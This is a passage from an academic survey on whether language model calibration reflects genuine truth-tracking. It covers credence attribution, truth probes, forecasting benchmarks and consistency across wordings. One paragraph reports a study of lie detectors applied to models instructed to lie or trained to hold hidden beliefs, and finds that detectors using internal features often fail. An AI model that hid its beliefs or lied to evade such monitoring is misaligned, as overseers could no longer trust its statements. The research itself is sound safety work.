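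Kadavath and colleagues' predictor was trained to predict correctness, but only a small part of what it learned was specific to the model. They trained each of two models to predict both its own success and the other's. Starting from the model whose success was being predicted raised the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.872 in one case and made no difference in the other. They also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what humans say. Their argument establishes a modest amount of self-knowledge but leaves open whether the models are sensitive to the facts.

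### Whether output probabilities are degrees of confidence

So far "confidence" has meant a number computed from a model's outputs, but researchers often write as though that number measured a state of mind. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They also argue that it is plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, current methods of measurement may fail to detect them.

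The case for literal meaning rests partly on what researchers say they want. Many of them want honest models, and they distinguish measuring a model's confidence from producing calibrated numbers. Any calibrated signal would be enough if they only wanted to attach useful percentages to answers. Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

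The best argument that models have credences is that credences would explain some of what models can do, such as moving through an environment described only in text and then describing its layout. Keeling and Street reply that statistical patterns in language might also explain this. Researchers can also use a model's internal features to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This suggests that the model has some attitude toward the statement, but that attitude could in principle be something like a desire that happens to correlate with truth.

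Keeling and Street's detailed objection to output probabilities is that they apply to tokens, while credences apply to propositions. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the next-token probabilities are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.10 for "Sure", 0.20 for "No", 0.12 for "probably" and 0.08 for irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider three rules for converting such a distribution into a credence.

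| Rule | Credence in this example | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | "Sure" affirms the statement too. |
| Add up all the affirmative words | 0.60 | Irrelevant words receive some probability, so affirmations and denials don't sum to 1. |
| Divide by the total for affirmations and denials | 0.75 | "Probably" also expresses an attitude, and the rule ignores it. |

A more complicated rule could include "probably", but it would have to combine the word's 12% probability with the degree of confidence the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this.

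Measuring how often sampled answers agree avoids some of these problems because it groups answers by meaning. The result still depends on settings the user chooses. Lowering the temperature or sampling only from the most likely tokens makes answers more uniform. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the whole distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so their measurements of semantic calibration avoid the temperature problem. Even then, Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would ensure that the distribution of a model's answers reflects its credences.

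Calibration can't supply that mechanism. A program that forecasts rain can be calibrated without believing anything, and badly overconfident people still have degrees of belief. Keeling and Street's doubts therefore weaken the inference from calibrated outputs to what a model believes, though the outputs remain just as useful as predictions.

Credences should also respond to evidence, which a reliability diagram doesn't test. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two post-trained models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions on science, trivia and arithmetic with different kinds of supporting or misleading passages. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions rose from 0.85 to 0.94 with a correct passage, but fell only to 0.83 with one that contradicted the facts, while accuracy dropped from 67% to 57%. On grade-school word problems, misleading passages raised its stated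 confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, although it answered only 2% correctly.

Kim and colleagues conclude that language models don't consistently adjust their confidence as Bayesian theory requires. The result for misleading passages could be read another way, because the stated confidence applies to whatever answer the model gives. Someone who trusted a false passage would change their answer and be confident in the new one. The test shows that confidence does not always track accuracy, but showing that the updating was faulty would require measuring confidence in the same answer before and after the passage.

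### Looking for truth inside the model

If outputs can't show whether a model represents truth, researchers can look at its internal features. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this approach on LLaMA 30b, an open base model, by training a probe, a small network that uses the model's features for a statement to predict whether the statement is true. The probe was right 83% of the time on statements about scientific facts that weren't in its training data. It was right only 41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. After further training that included negated statements about companies, its accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to 53%.

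The probe had evidently learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. Training on more negations might improve the probe, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would solve the deeper problem. To train a probe, researchers need statements with labels that everyone accepts. On those statements, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" and many other properties. Calibration has the same problem, because text usually agrees with the truth on benchmarks whose answer keys are undisputed.

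They also tested contrast-consistent search, which avoids labels by looking for a feature that gives a statement and its negation probabilities summing to one. The method met that requirement almost perfectly, but its accuracy was 50% to 57%. In most cases it had only learned which sentences contained a negation. Coherence can't identify truth even in principle, because probabilities for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the laws of probability as well as probabilities for "true" do.

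Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposed four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied these criteria and got more encouraging results. Large models' features distinguished true statements from false ones well, and the models' behavior changed reliably when the researchers shifted those features along the directions their probes had found. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects.

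The experiments on behavior matter most here because they test whether the model uses what the probe found, as the uncle example requires. They provide evidence of representation that no calibration result can. But a direction that represented common belief could also classify statements accurately and influence behavior. To rule this out, the test statements would have to include popular errors and truths that most people don't believe.

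A related test is whether detectors can tell when a model says something it doesn't believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated four detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. When models were instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the models trained to hold hidden beliefs, the detectors that used internal features or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because the way models were selected favored beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

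### Probabilities that never reach the reader

Calibrated probabilities may also fail to affect what a model says. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every response as "The answer is X". A reader who takes these responses at face value will be misled 15 times, with no way to tell which answers are wrong.

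DeVilling proposes that wording should depend on confidence, with plain statements above 90%, qualified ones from 60% to 80%, and explicit doubt below 60%. DeVilling argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to sound certain. This can only be part of the explanation, since a base model also gives a plain date for an unknown birthday when it imitates text that states birthdays that way.

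The objection doesn't make the internal probabilities less informative, and a researcher can recover them by sampling the question many times. But it limits what calibration can show about a model's assertions. If a model states an answer in the same words whether its probability is 55% or 99%, a single response omits information the model has about how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Forecasts of events after the training data end

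The two hypotheses' predictions should differ most on questions whose answers can't be in the training text, such as questions about events that happened after the text was collected. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model can answer questions about earlier events from memory, without forecasting.

A forecast is made before the outcome, so it can depend only on the outcome's causes, as a barometer reading depends on the air pressure that also brings the storm. Sensitivity here means that different causes would have changed both the forecast and the outcome.

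Common text can still contribute to a model's calibration on events after its training cutoff. Before the cutoff, people publish base rates, trends and predictions, and a model that reproduced the average published forecast could be calibrated if the forecasters were. Good calibration after the cutoff therefore rules out memorized outcomes but not copied forecasts. Ruling out copied forecasts as well would require the model to beat both the base rate and the consensus available in its training text.

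There is less theoretical reason to expect calibration here, because the guarantees from log loss apply only to text like the training text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that several large web collections change steadily from year to year, and that models predict text less well the further it is in time from their training data. Performance drops more when a model trained on older text predicts newer text than the other way round.

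*Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on text from before 1931. Its loss was higher on short descriptions of later events, rising most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelling off. A calibrated model could also show this rise, because it would spread its probability widely over events it could not predict well. Its average loss on later events would then match the uncertainty in its own distribution, so comparing the two would test calibration.

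Direct tests of base models' forecasts are scarce and hard to interpret. *FOReCAst* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested 13 small models on questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Eleven were base models with at most about 7 billion parameters. On yes-or-no questions, the base models were right 21% to 67% of the time, and their Brier scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 or better.

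These scores don't measure calibration against outcomes, however. Yuan and colleagues compare a model's confidence with a target based on the crowd's final forecast. If the crowd gave probability $P$ to what actually happened, the target is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\log_2(2P)}}.$$

This is 0.5 when $P$ is 0.5, and only 0.73 when $P$ is 1, so a model that is certain and right still loses points. The highest score, 0.82, is also odd. Under this formula, a model could reach it only if the crowd had given the actual outcome less than an even chance on over 60% of the questions, which is hard to believe of forecasts made just before the answers came in. The main method also generates several outputs and keeps the most confident one, which favors overconfidence. The results are little evidence of how a large modern base model would do with semantic confidence and a standard score.

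Work on other models shows how easily a calibration figure can mislead about truth-tracking. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested six open models on candidate drug targets and found calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.13. One, Qwen 3-8B, gave almost no probability to "Yes" for any candidate. Because 9% of the candidates were positive, its calibration error was 0.09, in the middle of the range, even though its forecasts did not separate positive candidates from negative ones. The figures also combine the years 2021 to 2026, so a low error could partly reflect memory of the outcomes.

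Accuracy figures don't have that problem, but they don't measure confidence. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from daily news and found that the accuracy of several, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell faster after the cutoff. One would expect this if much of their earlier success came from text about the events.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that scores on yes-or-no questions about research results barely declined for results published after the models' cutoffs, because scores on earlier results were already close to guessing. Without web search, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.47 on results published before its cutoff and 0.48 on later ones, and Claude Sonnet scored 0.49 and 0.57. Web search raised the scores on later results to 0.58 and 0.67, but they fell back to 0.49 and 0.58 when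 the search had a cutoff date, so the improvement apparently came from finding the published answers.

Other researchers train models on forecasting directly. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model with the log score on real outcomes and testing it on 293 Metaculus questions and 500 generated ones. The trained model was more accurate and better calibrated than models that were only prompted, including much larger ones. Because the labels are real outcomes, a proper score rewards calibration about the truth, whether or not text agrees with it. Calibration is again the expected result, and the gain in accuracy is more informative.

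*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports similar gains on open-ended questions about events after May 2025. The trained model's predictions were more accurate than those of Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, though slightly less accurate than those of some other models. Its probabilities for related events were also more consistent, improving by 44% on a measure based on whether someone could profit by betting against them. The better calibration carried over to ordinary factual and scientific questions. So training on outcomes can teach a model something general about when to be confident, but we can't tell from these models whether pretraining alone would have done so.

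### Agreement across wordings

If a model's confidence depended on a fact, it should stay the same when only the wording changes. Keeling and Street point out that it often doesn't. For example, "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities. GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for two colors of object even reversed when the colors swapped places in the sentence.

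A model can be calibrated in two question formats and still assign different confidence to the same answer in each. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in both formats and gives the same answers each time. In the first format, its confidence is 0.9 on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.5 on the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. In the second, its confidence is 0.7 on all 100, and it gets 70 right. The model is perfectly calibrated in both formats, but its confidence differs between them by 20 percentage points on every question. It is unclear which, if either, of the two numbers is the model's confidence in the answer.

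Agreement across many wordings, languages and layouts would be evidence that the model has one stable estimate for each statement, which representation requires. It would be weaker evidence of sensitivity, because a misconception can be just as stable as a fact. Some disagreement also fits the sceptic's view, since different wordings appear in different kinds of text and log loss rewards a model for giving each kind its own probabilities. Disagreement therefore counts against the idea that these probabilities are beliefs. For agreement to be evidence of truth-tracking, it has to hold on questions that most people get wrong.

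### Calibration that survives post-training

The sceptical argument begins with log loss, so it might not seem to apply to a model that was calibrated after training with another objective, such as reinforcement learning. Something other than log loss would have to explain that model's calibration.

A well-calibrated commercial assistant most likely inherited its calibration from the base model it was built on. Post-training may leave much of that calibration in place, or distort it in a way that a simple correction can largely undo. Developers may also train for calibration without publishing the details. An outsider usually can't tell from a good reliability diagram which of these causes produced it.

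Poor calibration after post-training isn't good evidence against truth-tracking either. If post-training has only exaggerated the model's confidence, that confidence still ranks its answers in the same order, so it still contains the information about which answers are true.

When the reward comes from a program that checks mathematical answers by calculation, the truth affects training directly, even if most people would give a different answer. Such training could make a model more sensitive to mathematical facts. But it rewards only right answers, which pushes the model's confidence toward certainty. The same stage of training could therefore improve truth-tracking and damage calibration.

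Müller and colleagues found calibration after long chains of reasoning. Base models in the earlier experiments lacked this kind of calibration, so it is unlikely to have come from them. If the result holds up, post-training can produce calibration through a different mechanism from the one that explains it in base models. But the questions came from scientific and mathematical datasets with accepted answers, so a model that had learned what experts usually write could have done equally well. The result would be strong evidence of truth-tracking only if it were repeated on questions where the usual written answer is wrong.
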